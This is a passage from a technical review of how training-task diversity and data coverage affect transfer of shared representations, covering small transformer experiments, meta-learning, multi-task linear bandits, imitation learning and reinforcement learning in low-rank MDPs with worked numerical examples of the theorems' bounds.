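In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a network trained on more tasks contains features it was never trained to output. They trained small transformers on 1, 2, 4, 8 or 16 tasks, either about integers (such as addition and greatest common divisors) or about permutations. They then froze each network and fitted linear predictors of quantities from tasks it had not been trained on.

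For integers, the share of variance these predictors explained rose from 0.20 with one training task to 0.37 with sixteen. For permutations, it rose from 0.21 with one task to 0.31 with eight and was 0.30 with sixteen. An untrained network already gave 0.215 for permutations, so training on a single permutation property added nothing measurable.

Transfer depended heavily on which tasks were in the set. The researchers fine-tuned the integer networks on 20 examples of subtracting one from a number:

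| Training tasks | Accuracy on subtracting one |
|---|---|
| none | 0% |
| four | 0.3% |
| eight, including adding one | 72% |
| the same set without adding one | 17% |
| sixteen, including adding one | 21% |
| sixteen, with twice as many training steps | 36% |

The drop from 72% to 17% suggests that much of the transfer to the new task came from one closely related task. This evidence is limited because removing a task also gives the others more training, and the results varied widely over three runs. The total number of training steps was fixed, so each task received half as much training with sixteen tasks as with eight. Accuracy on addition itself fell from 86% to 35%. Doubling the steps recovered only part of the lost accuracy on the new task.

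Even the best set transferred poorly to other tasks. With 20 examples, the eight-task network scored 8% on modular addition, under 1% on least common multiples and zero on sorting. In an initial comparison on unseen permutation properties, fine-tuned networks did no better than untrained ones, but the two groups had used different learning rates. With equal rates, pretraining on sixteen properties gave an advantage of 12 percentage points at one rate and 3 at the other.

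Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained transformers on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as finding the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The networks received only code numbers for the cities, not their coordinates. For most tasks, a linear predictor could recover the coordinates from a network trained on that task alone. One task was therefore often enough for a network to learn the two coordinates, which are the features all seven tasks share.

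Park compared networks using a similarity score from 0 to 1 and found that training on more tasks made them more alike. Networks trained on two or three tasks scored about 0.85 in the later layers, even when they shared no tasks. One task, deciding whether two line segments cross, could not be learned alone but could be learned alongside any other. As with parities, the other task helped gradient descent find features that the difficult task depended on.

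The similarity may be high because every task depends on the same two coordinates. When Meng and colleagues trained networks on separate sets of four permutation properties, the same kind of similarity score averaged only 0.27 to 0.36. Those properties describe different aspects of a permutation, such as its cycles or its longest increasing run, so no small set of features is enough to compute them all.

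Park then added 100 invented cities to a network trained on all seven tasks. Fine-tuning on angles involving these cities let the network use them in the other tasks too, but fine-tuning on distances did not. Combining distance with a second task usually gave worse results than the better of the two alone, and errors in the new cities' coordinates were almost ten times as large as with combinations that excluded distance. Broad pretraining did not guarantee that new inputs would fit into the shared representation. The diversity theorems do not cover this case, because they require the training inputs to cover the new ones, and the new cities were absent from pretraining.

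### Evidence that diversity does not help

Kumar, Deleu and Bengio (2022), in *The Effect of Diversity in Meta-Learning*, report the most direct challenge to the idea that more diverse training tasks improve transfer. They trained six methods for learning from a few images, using four datasets and eight ways of choosing the training tasks. Choosing more varied tasks than uniform sampling provides did not significantly improve accuracy and sometimes reduced it. Repeating a handful of tasks throughout training gave accuracy close to that of uniform sampling.

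Their diversity score is based on the volume spanned by a pretrained network's features for the image classes. Uniform sampling scores 1, and the most varied sampler scored 12.86. Four others scored about zero, but two of these still presented new tasks throughout training. One used a single task per batch, and the other filled each batch with copies of one task. Over a whole run, both can show the network as many classes as uniform sampling does, so a score near zero doesn't mean that the training tasks miss any features.

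Repeating a handful of tasks is a more serious test. A few five-class tasks cannot cover a network with hundreds of features, but as in the ResNet-50 example, the new classes may need only features that the training classes already use. Good results in that case are consistent with the theorems, but they show that a small $\nu$ does not reliably predict failure.

Collins and colleagues, in their paper on MAML and ANIL, interpret an earlier version of these results differently and point out that most of the methods performed worse with fewer tasks. They also note that Bouniot and colleagues improved accuracy by changing the training objective to make the heads more diverse. The tasks stayed the same, so this improvement does not show that collecting more varied tasks would help.

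Some researchers use "diversity" for variation outside the shared subspace. *Statistical Insight into Meta-Learning via Predictor Subspace Characterization* (Datta, Hengartner and colleagues, 2025) measured the effect of this variation by simulating 100 regression tasks with 100 inputs and ten shared directions, using a linear Bayesian model and no neural network. Predictions on a new task explained 65% of the variance in its labels when the shared directions held only about 36% of the total variance, and 92% when they held 92%. The tasks used the shared directions equally well in both cases, so the less accurate predictions in the first case were due to features that matched only roughly.

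How similar the training tasks are to the new task can also matter more than how diverse they are, as in the sampling experiments in *Meta-learning to Address Data Shift in Time Series Classification*.

### Separating coverage from the number of tasks

The table sorts the experiments by whether their main comparison changed the features that the training tasks cover.

| Study | Meaning of diversity | Change in coverage |
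|---|---|---|
| Collins and colleagues, MAML and ANIL | evenness of the heads | none; all directions covered, some weakly |
| Collins and colleagues, ReLU networks | balance of labels across tasks | yes, between one task and many |
| Raventós and colleagues | number of weight vectors | none once eight independent vectors are present |
| Kwon and colleagues | separate directions in the task groups | yes, inside against outside the span |
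| Meng and colleagues | number of tasks | likely but unmeasured |
| Park | number and kind of tasks | little; most single tasks reveal the coordinates |
| Kumar and colleagues | volume spanned by class features | unmeasured |
| Datta and colleagues | variance outside the shared subspace | none |

A cleaner test for ordinary networks would replace a task instead of removing it. In the integer experiment, one could replace the add-one task with an unrelated task of similar difficulty, keeping the number of tasks and the training per task the same. Repeating this for each training task and several new tasks would show whether transfer fails only when the training tasks lose a feature that the new task needs. Comparing the result with $\nu$ would require fitting linear heads on the frozen features, because fine-tuning all the weights can create features that pretraining did not produce.

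## Diversity conditions for bandits and imitation learning

Unlike the learners in the settings so far, a learner that takes actions helps create its own training data. For example, a shop sees how a customer reacts only to the product it recommended, and a robot's mistakes change what its camera shows next. Bandits and imitation learning are the simplest such settings because the learner does not have to model how its actions change the world.

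### Linear bandits and regret

In each round of a linear bandit, the learner picks an action, described by a vector $a$ of $d$ numbers, and receives the reward $\langle\theta,a\rangle$ plus noise. It does not know $\theta$ and never sees the rewards of the actions it passed over. Its regret over $n$ rounds is the expected reward it loses by not always picking the best action:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(\max_a\langle\theta,a\rangle-\langle\theta,a_i\rangle\Big).$$

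In the multi-task version, the learner plays $T$ bandits at the same time, and task $t$ has $\theta_t=Bw_t$, where $B$ is a matrix of $k$ features shared by all tasks. A task might be one customer, with films as the actions. Most guarantees bound the total regret on these $T$ training tasks and do not cover new tasks.

*Impact of Representation Learning in Linear Bandits* (Yang, Hu et al., 2020) first studies a learner that receives a fresh list of random actions in each round. The learning is split into a few stages of growing length, which for 10,000 rounds end after rounds 100, 1,000, about 3,200 and 10,000. Within a stage, the learner always takes the action that looks best under its current estimate. After each stage, it refits the features and all the heads jointly to that stage's data. It doesn't need to explore deliberately, because the random lists already lead it to try actions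 in every direction.

Up to logarithmic factors, the total regret is of order

$$T\sqrt{kn}+\sqrt{dkTn},$$

compared with $T\sqrt{dn}$ for learning each task separately. The first term is the cost of learning the heads if the features are known, and the second is the cost of learning the features. With $d=1000$ and $k=10$, sharing lowers the bound by about 19% for 20 tasks and by 80% for 1,000 tasks. The theorem requires $n$ to be at least $d^2$, which is a million rounds per task here.

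No algorithm can improve on this order. To see where the second term comes from, suppose the tasks form $k$ equal groups and all tasks in a group have the same $\theta$. The learner then faces $k$ separate bandits with $d$ unknowns and $nT/k$ rounds each, so its total regret is of order $k\sqrt{d\,nT/k}=\sqrt{dkTn}$.

This result does not assume diverse heads, because the total squared error of the joint fit on its own data is of order $k(d+T)$ for any heads. If no task uses a feature, that feature never affects a reward, so the learner loses nothing by getting it wrong.

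Yang and colleagues also tested the method on images of handwritten digits. Each task was a pair of digits. The learner saw one image of each and earned a reward for picking the larger. Sharing features clearly beat learning each task separately with both 10 and 45 tasks, for every $k$ they tried.

### Learning the features before using them

Yang and colleagues do assume diversity when the learner can choose any action in a ball or ellipsoid, requiring the diversity level $\nu$ to be within a constant factor of $1/k$. The learner first plays random actions and estimates the features by the method of moments. It then plays each learned direction repeatedly to fit the heads, and commits to the action that looks best for each task. The regret is of order $d^{1.5}k\sqrt{Tn}+kT\sqrt n$, which improves on separate learning only if $T$ exceeds $dk^2$, or 100,000 tasks in the running example.

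Yang, Lei and colleagues (2022), in *Nearly Minimax Algorithms for Linear Bandits with Shared Representation*, lower this threshold to about $k$ tasks. Their method, like that of Niu and colleagues, averages each task's data into an estimate of $\theta_t$ before combining tasks. Their proof divides by the smallest singular value of the matrix of heads. Duong, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Beyond Task Diversity*, point out that this step relies on a diversity assumption that Yang, Lei and colleagues do not state.

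The diversity assumption seems avoidable for regret on the training tasks. Let $E$ be the matrix of errors in the estimated $\theta_t$, and let $\lVert E\rVert$ be its largest singular value. For any heads, the parts of the true $\theta_t$ outside the learned subspace have a total squared length of at most $4k\lVert E\rVert^2$. With $n_1$ exploratory rounds per task and $T\le d$, $\lVert E\rVert^2$ is of order $d^2/n_1$. The bound on the average per task is then of order $d^2k/(n_1T)$, which matches the order of the bound the proof obtains from diversity.

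*Near-Optimal Representation Learning for Linear Bandits and Linear RL* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) explicitly drops the diversity assumption. In each round, the learner considers every combination of features and heads that fits the data well enough, rather than committing to one estimate of the features. It then takes the actions with the highest total predicted reward under the most favourable combination. If the rewards are lower than predicted, the learner rules that combination out. Sharing features shrinks the set of plausible combinations. A combination's total squared distance from the best fit can be at most of order $k(d+T)$, compared with $dT$ when the tasks are learned separately.

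This method also works when the available actions differ between tasks and change from round to round, even if an adversary chooses them. However, nobody knows how to run it efficiently. If the shared features predict expected rewards only to within $\zeta$, the regret bound grows by $\sqrt d\,\zeta$ for each round of each task, which is about 0.03 when $\zeta=0.001$ and $d=1000$.

In *Multi-task Representation Learning with Stochastic Linear Bandits*, Cella, Lounici and colleagues (2022) replace the fixed number of features with a penalty on the singular values of the matrix of all $\theta_t$, so the learner does not need to know $k$. The regret has the same order as in the first result of Yang and colleagues.

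The table gives each bound divided by the bound for separate learning, with $d=1000$ and $k=10$, ignoring constants and logarithms. A value above 1 means the theorem shows no benefit from sharing.

| Result | Actions | 20 tasks | 1,000 tasks | Assumes diverse heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | random lists | 0.81 | 0.20 | no |
| Yang and colleagues, 2020 | ellipsoid | 71 | 10 | yes |
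| Yang and colleagues, 2022 | ball | 0.72 | 0.11 | yes |
| Hu and colleagues | any bounded set | 0.81 | 0.20 | no |
| Cella and colleagues | random lists | 0.81 | 0.20 | no |

Lin and Moothedath (2026) combine the two approaches in *RepUCB* by learning the features first and then acting optimistically. They report a regret of order $\sqrt{dkTn}$. This is below the lower bounds for unit noise, so it can hold only under the paper's extra conditions on the ratio of noise to signal. Their theorem also requires exploration that grows with the square of the condition number of the task covariance, so it would require up to 81 times as much exploration for the earlier nine-to-one split of heads as for an even split.

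### Low regret on the training tasks and transfer to a new task

Low total regret on the training tasks is weak evidence that the learner will do well on a new task. If the new task uses a feature that none of the training tasks used, the learner loses reward in every round while the representation stays frozen.

Duong and colleagues show that if the part of the new $\theta$ outside the learned subspace has squared length $s$, the regret with frozen features over $m$ rounds is at most of order $k\sqrt m+ms$. Suppose $d=100$, $k=5$ and $m$ is a million. Learning from scratch gives a regret of about 100,000. Frozen features give about 15,000 if $s=0.01$, but about 505,000 if $s=0.5$. The regret from missing features grows in proportion to $m$, while the regret of learning from scratch grows only as $\sqrt m$, so a long task needs more accurate features.

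*Towards Understanding the Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Decision Process* (Lu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction for nonlinear features. Its regret bound on the training tasks needs no condition on the spread of the heads. Its transfer result requires the new head to lie in the span of the training heads and the training data to cover the new task's inputs.

A bound on total regret also does not guarantee low regret on every training task. With 1,000 tasks of a million rounds each, $d=100$ and $k=5$, Hu and colleagues' bound is about 29 million. The regret on a single task is at most 2 million, so the bound could hold even if 14 tasks received the worst possible reward in every round.

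### Tasks that arrive one after another

When tasks arrive in sequence, the learner applies features learned from earlier tasks to each new one, so diversity matters again. Duong and colleagues describe a 2022 method by Qin and colleagues that assumes every large enough subset of tasks covers all the features. An online shop could not guarantee this, because its first thousand customers might all have similar tastes.

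Yang and colleagues (2022) propose a test for missing features, assuming that every $\theta_t$ has length one. The learner estimates $\theta_t$ using only its current features. If the estimate's length is clearly below one, the learner explores all $d$ directions and adds the missing one to its features. However, the proof bounds the error by the shortfall in length, which is wrong, as Duong and colleagues noticed. An estimate of length 0.99 falls short by only 0.01 but can miss a part of length 0.14, because $0.99^2+0.14^2$ is about 1. The regret bound for tasks in sequence therefore lacks a valid proof.

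Duong and colleagues give the first useful bound for this setting without diversity. Their algorithm explores all $d$ directions on a random selection of tasks and uses its current features on the rest. Each exploration lowers the weight of candidate subspaces that do not fit the new estimate. The regret is of order

$$Tk\sqrt n+T^{2/3}n^{2/3}dk^{1/3}+Td^2+nkd.$$

This beats separate learning only if $n$ is well above $d^2$ and $T$ is well above $k\sqrt n$. In the running example, that means well over a million rounds per task and well over 10,000 tasks.

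The experiment tested the algorithm on 4,000 tasks with ten input dimensions, where the second feature first appeared at task 2,501 and the third at task 3,501. The algorithm had lower regret than both learning each task separately and the method that assumes diversity. The theory would require more than $10^{31}$ candidate subspaces even for this small problem, so the experiment used 100,000 random ones. The algorithm still did better than both alternatives when the true subspace was not among them.

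### Imitation and the growth of small errors

In imitation learning, the learner sees demonstrations of each task but no rewards. Behaviour cloning turns this into ordinary supervised learning, with the demonstrator's states as inputs and its actions as labels. The earlier bounds then limit the error on states the demonstrator visits. But the imitator's mistakes can take it to other states, where it has no examples to follow.

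Suppose the imitator makes its first mistake with probability at most 0.01 at each step, and a mistake causes a loss of up to 1 at that step and every later one. The expected total loss over $H$ steps is then at most $0.01\times H(H+1)/2$. This bound is 0.55 for ten steps and about 50 for a hundred, so it grows almost a hundredfold when the number of steps grows tenfold.

Arora, Du and colleagues (2020), in *Provable Representation Learning for Imitation Learning via Bi-level Optimization*, combine this argument with the theory of randomly drawn tasks. For a finite class $\Phi$ of candidate representations and $K$ possible actions, the expected extra cost on a new task is of order

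$$H^2\left(\gamma+\sqrt{\frac{\log|\Phi|}{T}}+\sqrt{\frac{K}{n}}\right),$$

where $\gamma$ measures how closely the best shared representation can reproduce the experts' choices. The new task has as many samples as each training task. With ten steps, four actions, $\log|\Phi|=100$ and an allowed extra cost of 1, the bound requires about a million tasks with 40,000 samples each. Doubling the number of steps multiplies both numbers by 16.

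If the demonstrations show states but not actions, the learner must also experiment in the environment to find out which actions lead to those states. With four actions, this multiplies both requirements by at least 16 again.

Far fewer tasks were enough in their experiments, which used 1 to 16 experts. In one environment, a simulated swimmer had to move at a target velocity that differed between tasks. With only two or four experts, learning from scratch eventually outperformed learning with the frozen representation as demonstrations of the new task accumulated. This also happened when the learner used the frozen features for reinforcement learning instead of imitation. More experts improved the representation in both cases.

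### Imitating controllers that cover the new one

Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Task Imitation Learning for Linear Dynamical Systems*, replace random tasks with a coverage condition. The state is a vector of $d$ numbers, and the next state is a linear function of the current state and the action, plus noise. Each demonstrator computes an action of $p$ numbers from $k$ shared linear features, so its head is a matrix with $p$ rows. With unit noise, the excess risk on the new demonstrator's states is of order

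$$\frac{dk}{c\,nT}+\frac{kp}{m},$$

up to logarithms, where $c$ is the covariance dominance constant. Learning the new controller directly would cost $dp/m$.

Their diversity condition concerns the coefficients that combine the training heads into the new one. When $p=1$, it requires the earlier factor $T\sum_t a_t^2$ to stay below a constant. The training controllers therefore have to use only the features that the new controller needs. As written, the condition also holds for a new controller that uses only features absent from training, because the formula omits those features. A user must separately check that the new head lies in the span of the training heads.

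State coverage also depends on the demonstrators. A controller that quickly corrects every disturbance produces states that hardly vary. In the earlier example of two sequences with variances of 1.3 and 5.3, training on the steadier one and transferring to the other gives $c=0.25$. Noise keeps $c$ above zero, but highly skilled demonstrators may provide poor data for imitating a less steady one.

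The growth of errors depends on stability rather than the number of steps. If a deviation shrinks to a fraction $a$ of its size at each step, a constant action error adds up to at most $1/(1-a)$ times its one-step effect. The bound on the squared distance between the imitator's and demonstrator's paths contains the square of this factor, which is 4 for $a=0.5$, 100 for $a=0.9$ and 10,000 for $a=0.99$. The bound depends only logarithmically on the length of the path.

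In one simulation, observations had 50 dimensions and actions had two. Learning four shared features from nine controllers reduced the number of weights needed to imitate a tenth from 100 to 8. The imitator that used these features stayed closer to the demonstrator's path than one trained on the new task alone, and it kept the system stable more often. Its advantage was largest with few demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues also compared 5, 10 and 20 training tasks in camera-based experiments on balancing a pole. More training tasks helped when demonstrations of the new task were scarce, but training on the new task alone worked better once they were plentiful.

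Training on one task can be enough if the learned representation captures the information needed for the next. In *RAIL* (2026), a student learns to imitate a teacher that receives different observations. In all three environments tested, a student using a frozen representation from one task did about as well on a second task as a student trained from scratch. Each test used only one pair of tasks from the same environment, so the results do not show how broadly features learned from a single task transfer.

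### Continuous actions and states off the demonstrated path

Growth as $H^2$ can be avoided when actions come from a finite list. According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), Foster and colleagues showed in 2024 that a different loss can remove the harmful dependence on the number of steps.

Imitation errors can be much larger when actions are continuous. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that the error of simple imitators can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even when the demonstrator's system is stable. An imitator may match the demonstrator on the demonstrated path but respond wrongly close to it, so each deviation causes a larger one. If deviations grow by 10% per step, an initial error of 0.01 becomes 1.2 after 50 steps and 138 after 100. The linear controllers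 above avoid this because data that vary in every direction determine a linear function everywhere.

In the paper's experiments, ordinary cloning with squared error suffered badly from this growth. A diffusion model that generates actions did better, and committing to four or eight actions at a time improved the results further. The paper also proves that ordinary cloning avoids the problem if the demonstrator's data are sufficiently spread out. For a shared representation, adding demonstrators with different heads is therefore not enough unless the data also include states close to the new demonstrator's path but not on it.

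## Coverage and diversity in reinforcement learning with shared dynamics

In full reinforcement learning, an action affects both the reward and the states the agent visits next. The agent has to learn how each task responds to its actions, and it can learn this only for situations in its data. Training tasks that use every feature evenly may therefore still not be enough, because the agent may never have visited the states where some feature matters.

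The standard model of such a task is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each of $H$ steps, the agent observes a state $s$ and picks an action $a$. It receives a reward $r(s,a)$, and the next state is $s'$ with probability $P(s'\mid s,a)$. These probabilities are the task's dynamics. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and its value is its expected total reward.

### Dynamics that are linear in a few features

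In a low-rank MDP, $k$ features of the state and action and $k$ features of the next state determine the dynamics:

$$P(s'\mid s,a)=\langle \phi(s,a),\,\mu(s')\rangle .$$

A linear MDP has the same form, but the agent knows $\phi$ in advance and the reward is also linear in $\phi$. *Representation Learning for Online and Offline RL in Low-rank MDPs* (2021) points out that not knowing $\phi$ makes the problem much harder. In the multi-task version, all tasks share an unknown $\phi$, while $\mu$ and the reward can differ between tasks.

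This structure brings back linear heads. Let $V(s')$ be the reward that the agent can expect from $s'$ onwards. The expected total reward after taking action $a$ in state $s$ is then

$$r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V(s')=r(s,a)+\Big\langle \phi(s,a),\ \sum_{s'}V(s')\,\mu(s')\Big\rangle .$$

The last sum is a vector of $k$ weights for any $V$, so an agent that knows $\phi$ only has to fit one such head for each step.

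A common special case is the block MDP, in which every observation belongs to exactly one hidden state. For a robot with a camera, the hidden state might be the room it is in, and thousands of images could show the same room. The representation then only has to encode the room and the action.

### Diverse heads and a room that nobody enters

Suppose a robot moves through a building with three rooms, and the reward at the last step depends only on which room it is in. Three features, one per room, are enough for that step. Each of the three training tasks rewards a different room, so the heads are $(1,0,0)$, $(0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1)$. The diversity level $\nu$ is $1/3$, the highest possible value for three features and unit-length heads.

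Now suppose the third room is behind a door that the robot never opened in any training task. The data contain no images of that room, and every reward in the third task is zero. A network could give images of the third room any features without affecting its training loss. If a new task rewards the third room, the learned representation is no help. As with any feature missing from the data, an estimate of $\nu$ from fitted heads may not reveal the problem.

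If the robot enters the third room in only one episode out of 1,000, the data contain little information about that room. The smallest eigenvalue of the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the states and actions in the data measures this coverage. It is $0.001$ here, but would be $1/3$ if the robot ended up in each room equally often. A transfer guarantee therefore requires training tasks that cover the new task's rewards and dynamics, and data that cover the states that matter.

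### Data that activate every feature

Lu, Huang and Du (2021), in *On the Power of Multitask Representation Learning in Linear MDP*, assume diverse heads, meaning that at every step the heads that predict the best achievable total reward are spread about evenly over the $k$ features. They measure the coverage of the new task's data separately. The heads depend on the dynamics as well as the rewards, so a user cannot calculate them without solving the tasks.

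Their measure of coverage is

$$\kappa=\frac{1}{\lambda_{\min}\big(\mathbb{E}[\hat\phi\,\hat\phi^\top]\big)},$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest eigenvalue and the average is over the new task's data. In the three-room example, $\kappa$ is 3 with even visits and 1,000 with rare ones.

The method works backwards from the last step. At each step it samples states and actions, estimates the total reward that follows, and fits the features and heads jointly over all training tasks. It then freezes the features and repeats the procedure on the new task with new heads. For linear features, the loss in value on the new task is at most of order

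$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{\kappa k}{m}+\frac{d^2k^2}{nT}+\frac{dk^2}{n}} .$$

With $d=1000$ and $k=10$, $\kappa$ is about 10 under good coverage but can be 1,000 under bad coverage, in which case the new task needs 100 times as many samples even though the features are the same. The theorem also requires $n$ to be well above $d^2k^2$, or 100 million samples per training task. By the same analysis, that is about enough to learn each training task alone, so the theorem proves a saving only on the new task.

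Lu and colleagues tested the effect of coverage in a grid world with 19 free cells, where the observations also contained 81 noise values. Even with the true features, the agent needed about 1,000 samples to perform well reliably when most samples came from the starting cell. It needed about 300 when the samples were spread evenly over the cells.

The method requires a simulator that can start the agent in any state, for both the training tasks and the new task. A robot in a real building has no such simulator, so it must walk to a room to learn about it.

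### New dynamics as a mixture of old ones

*Provable Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Feng and colleagues, 2022) presents REFUEL, an algorithm that needs no simulator. REFUEL explores all training tasks without using rewards. It repeatedly fits a joint model of their dynamics, then directs the agent in each task towards states and actions whose features are still rare in the data. It stops when the remaining uncertainty, combined over the tasks, is small.

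For the features to transfer, the new dynamics must be close to a fixed combination of the training dynamics:

$$P_0(s'\mid s,a)\approx\sum_{t=1}^{T}c_t\,P_t(s'\mid s,a),\qquad c_t\ge 0 .$$

Suppose a robot's wheels slip with probability 0.1 in one training task and 0.3 in another. A new floor with a slip probability of 0.2 is an equal mixture of the two. A floor with a slip probability of 0.4 would need the coefficients $-0.5$ and $1.5$, which the condition rules out.

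The condition on states is much stricter than in the three-room example. In every training task, some policy must reach every raw state with at least a minimum probability density. If the states are camera images, the robot must be able to see every possible image. Cheng and colleagues also assume that a model's largest error is at most a constant times its average error over all states and actions.

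With frozen features, the loss in value on the new task is at most of order

$$H\sqrt{k}\,\xi+\frac{H\max(k,\sqrt p)}{\sqrt m},$$

if the new task's data cover all the learned features. Here $\xi$ is the error that the frozen features leave in the new dynamics, and $p$ measures the complexity of the reward function. As in regression, more data from the new task do not reduce the first term. The agent receives the new reward function as an input, and it need not be linear in the features.

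Their bound on the training data gives little reason to add tasks. For ten features, four actions and ten steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, it is about 35 times lower than the earlier single-task bound they compare it with. But it is almost the same for one training task as for a thousand, because over 99% of it comes from terms that do not contain $T$. The learner still has to explore each task enough to find good exploration policies for it.

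### Combinations that depend on the next state

Agarwal, Song and colleagues (2022), in *Provable Benefits of Representational Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, allow the coefficients to change with the next state:

$$\mu_0(s')=\sum_{t=1}^{T}\alpha_t(s')\,\mu_t(s') .$$

Suppose one training building is entirely in daylight and another, with the same floor plan, is entirely in lamplight. The new building has daylight in its east rooms and lamplight in its west rooms. No fixed mixture of the two training buildings describes it, because any mixture that produces lamplit images of the west rooms also produces lamplit images of the east rooms. If the coefficients can depend on the image, the daylit images can come from the first building and the lamplit ones from the second.

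The coefficients can be negative, so the floor with a slip probability of 0.4 is allowed too. They become large when the new task often produces states that are rare in training. If an image appears half the time in the new task but only 1% of the time in the one training task that shows it, its coefficient is 50. The bound on the number of training samples grows with the cube of the largest coefficient, so a largest coefficient of 50 makes the bound 125,000 times as large as a largest coefficient of 1 does.

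Their algorithm, RepTransfer, needs simulators for the training tasks but not for the new one:

1. In each training task, explore without rewards until some policy produces every feature often enough.
2. For every pair of training tasks, run one task's exploratory policy up to some step, then draw the next state from the other task's simulator.
3. Put that state into a simulator with a random action, and record the state that follows.
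4. Fit one representation to all these records by maximum likelihood, with separate next-state features for each task.
5. In the new task, freeze the representation and estimate values by linear regression. Add a bonus to actions whose features are rare in the data so far, so that the agent tries them.

The exchange of states in steps 2 and 3 replaces the assumption of covariance dominance. Theorems for regression have to assume that the new task's inputs resemble the training inputs, because nothing guarantees it. In an MDP, every state after the first results from an earlier transition. If the exploratory policies cover all features at one step and the new dynamics combine the training dynamics, the exchanged data contain every state that the new task can produce at the next step, even before the agent has entered that task. Agarwal and colleagues prove that the corresponding assumptions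 are too weak for transfer in supervised learning.

Over $m$ episodes of the new task, the regret is of order $\bar\alpha H^2k^{1.5}\sqrt m$, where $\bar\alpha$ is the sum of the largest coefficients of each training task. For a fixed mixture, $\bar\alpha$ is 1, and the regret has the same order as the standard guarantee for an agent that knows the true features.

The bound on samples per training task is too large to guide data collection, so the result shows only what is possible. The bound contains the product $A^4k^5H^7$, where $A$ is the number of actions. With $A=4$ actions, $k=10$ features and $H=10$ steps, that product alone is over $10^{14}$. The bound also grows in proportion to $m$, because an error in the frozen features can reduce the reward in every episode.

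### Why exploring each task separately can fail

Agarwal and colleagues also prove that the simulators are necessary unless the tasks satisfy a stronger condition. In their example, each episode has two steps and begins in one of two hidden states. In hidden state 1, action 1 leads to a reward, and in hidden state 2, action 2 does. The hidden dynamics are the same in every task, but the observations differ. One training task has observations red 1 and red 2, and the other has blue 1 and blue 2.

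The correct representation groups red 1 with blue 1 and red 2 with blue 2, while a wrong one groups red 1 with blue 2 and red 2 with blue 1. Both fit the training tasks perfectly, because each task has its own next-state features, which can swap the two codes. The agent gets no evidence about which grouping is right, however many episodes it plays, so in the worst case it picks the wrong one at least half the time.

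The new task shows both colours. An agent that relies on the wrong grouping takes the same action for red 1 and blue 2, although they require different actions. Its average reward is 0.5, while the best policy always earns 1. The training tasks here cover every hidden state and every observation, but they provide no evidence that links the two sets of observations.

The agent can get that evidence by exchanging states between tasks. If it puts blue 1 into the red task's simulator and tries action 1, it gets the same outcome as for red 1. Without simulators, the agent can still succeed if it observes every raw state in every training task. Agarwal and colleagues consider this condition generally too strong in practice, and the amount of training it requires grows with the number of observable states.

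They tested both cases on a "combination lock", an environment where the agent must choose correctly at each of 25 steps to get the full reward. They used five training tasks. The table shows the average number of episodes needed to solve the new task.

| Method | All tasks show the same kinds of observation | Each training task has its own observations |
|---|---|---|
| Features from one training task | not solved | not solved |
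| Features from all tasks, explored separately | 8,006 | not solved |
| Features from all tasks, with exchanged states | 7,790 | 7,764 |
| True features | 7,048 | 7,336 |
| No pretraining | 181,450 | 85,000 |

Features from a single task failed because two hidden states can behave identically in one task and differently in another. The figures without pretraining are rough, especially the 181,450, which has a standard deviation of 147,600 over five runs.

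### Training tasks that are too similar

Sam, Chen and Yu (2024), in *The Limits of Transfer Reinforcement Learning with Latent Low-rank Structure*, let each training task have its own $k$ features, but the new task's features must lie in the span of all the training features combined. The coefficient $\alpha$ is the largest weight needed to build the new features from the training features when the weights are chosen to keep that largest weight as small as possible.

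Suppose two training tasks have one feature each, separated by an angle of slightly under 6 degrees, and the new task's feature lies in their span, perpendicular to the first. Building the new feature requires subtracting two nearly equal vectors and multiplying the difference by about 10, which magnifies any error in the learned features by a similar factor.

Sam and colleagues prove that this sample requirement is unavoidable. They construct two problems whose optimal values differ by at most $1/\alpha$ everywhere but whose new tasks need perpendicular features. Telling the problems apart takes order $\alpha^2$ training samples. A learner with fewer samples may choose useless features and would do better to ignore the training tasks.

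Their algorithm needs a number of training samples proportional to $\alpha^2$, which is therefore optimal. They calculate that RepTransfer's requirement grows as $\alpha^5$. With $\alpha=10$, those factors are 100 and 100,000. However, their bound for low-rank MDPs grows with the number of states times the number of actions, which rules out camera images, whereas the bound for RepTransfer depends only on the logarithm of the number of candidate representations.

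Diversity also matters within each training task. The optimal values must involve all $k$ of the task's features, because the algorithm extracts the features from those values. It therefore cannot recover a feature that never affects the best achievable reward, even with a perfect simulator.

Extra training tasks never increase $\alpha$, but they can make the new task harder to learn. The learner cannot tell which features the new task will use and may have to keep all of them. With 20 training tasks of ten features each, it could have to keep 200 features. The regret bound grows with the number of features to the power 1.5, so it would be about 90 times as large as with only the ten relevant features. If the tasks' features overlap, the learner can remove the redundant ones, but this takes more training samples.

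### Learning from fixed datasets

Hospitals and robotics groups often have data from several tasks but cannot collect more. *Offline Multitask Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies this setting for low-rank MDPs and finds that learning the representation jointly improves on learning each task alone. A learner can then use the features on a new task to learn from a fixed dataset, learn through fresh interaction, or explore before any reward is known.

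With fixed data, the agent cannot correct an overoptimistic estimate by trying the action. The usual remedy is pessimism, which means subtracting a penalty from the estimated value of poorly covered actions. The method of Cheng and colleagues for a new task with fixed data uses the penalty

$$\xi+\beta\sqrt{\phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi},$$

where $\beta$ is a constant and $\Lambda$ adds up $\phi\phi^\top$ over the dataset. The quantity under the root is roughly one divided by the number of samples in the direction $\phi$. With $\beta=1$ and $\xi=0$, an action with 10,000 relevant samples loses 0.01 and one with four samples loses 0.5. The agent would then prefer a well-tested action with an estimated value of 0.6 to a barely tested one with 0.9.

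In this formula, $\xi$ is the same for all states, so one poorly learned region raises the penalty everywhere. Bose, Du and Fazel (2024), in *Offline Multi-task Transfer RL with Representational Penalization*, instead estimate the uncertainty of the learned representation separately at each point. A state that is rare in one dataset can have low uncertainty if other datasets cover it well. The resulting bound for the new task depends on the actual data and does not require uniformly good coverage in every training task.

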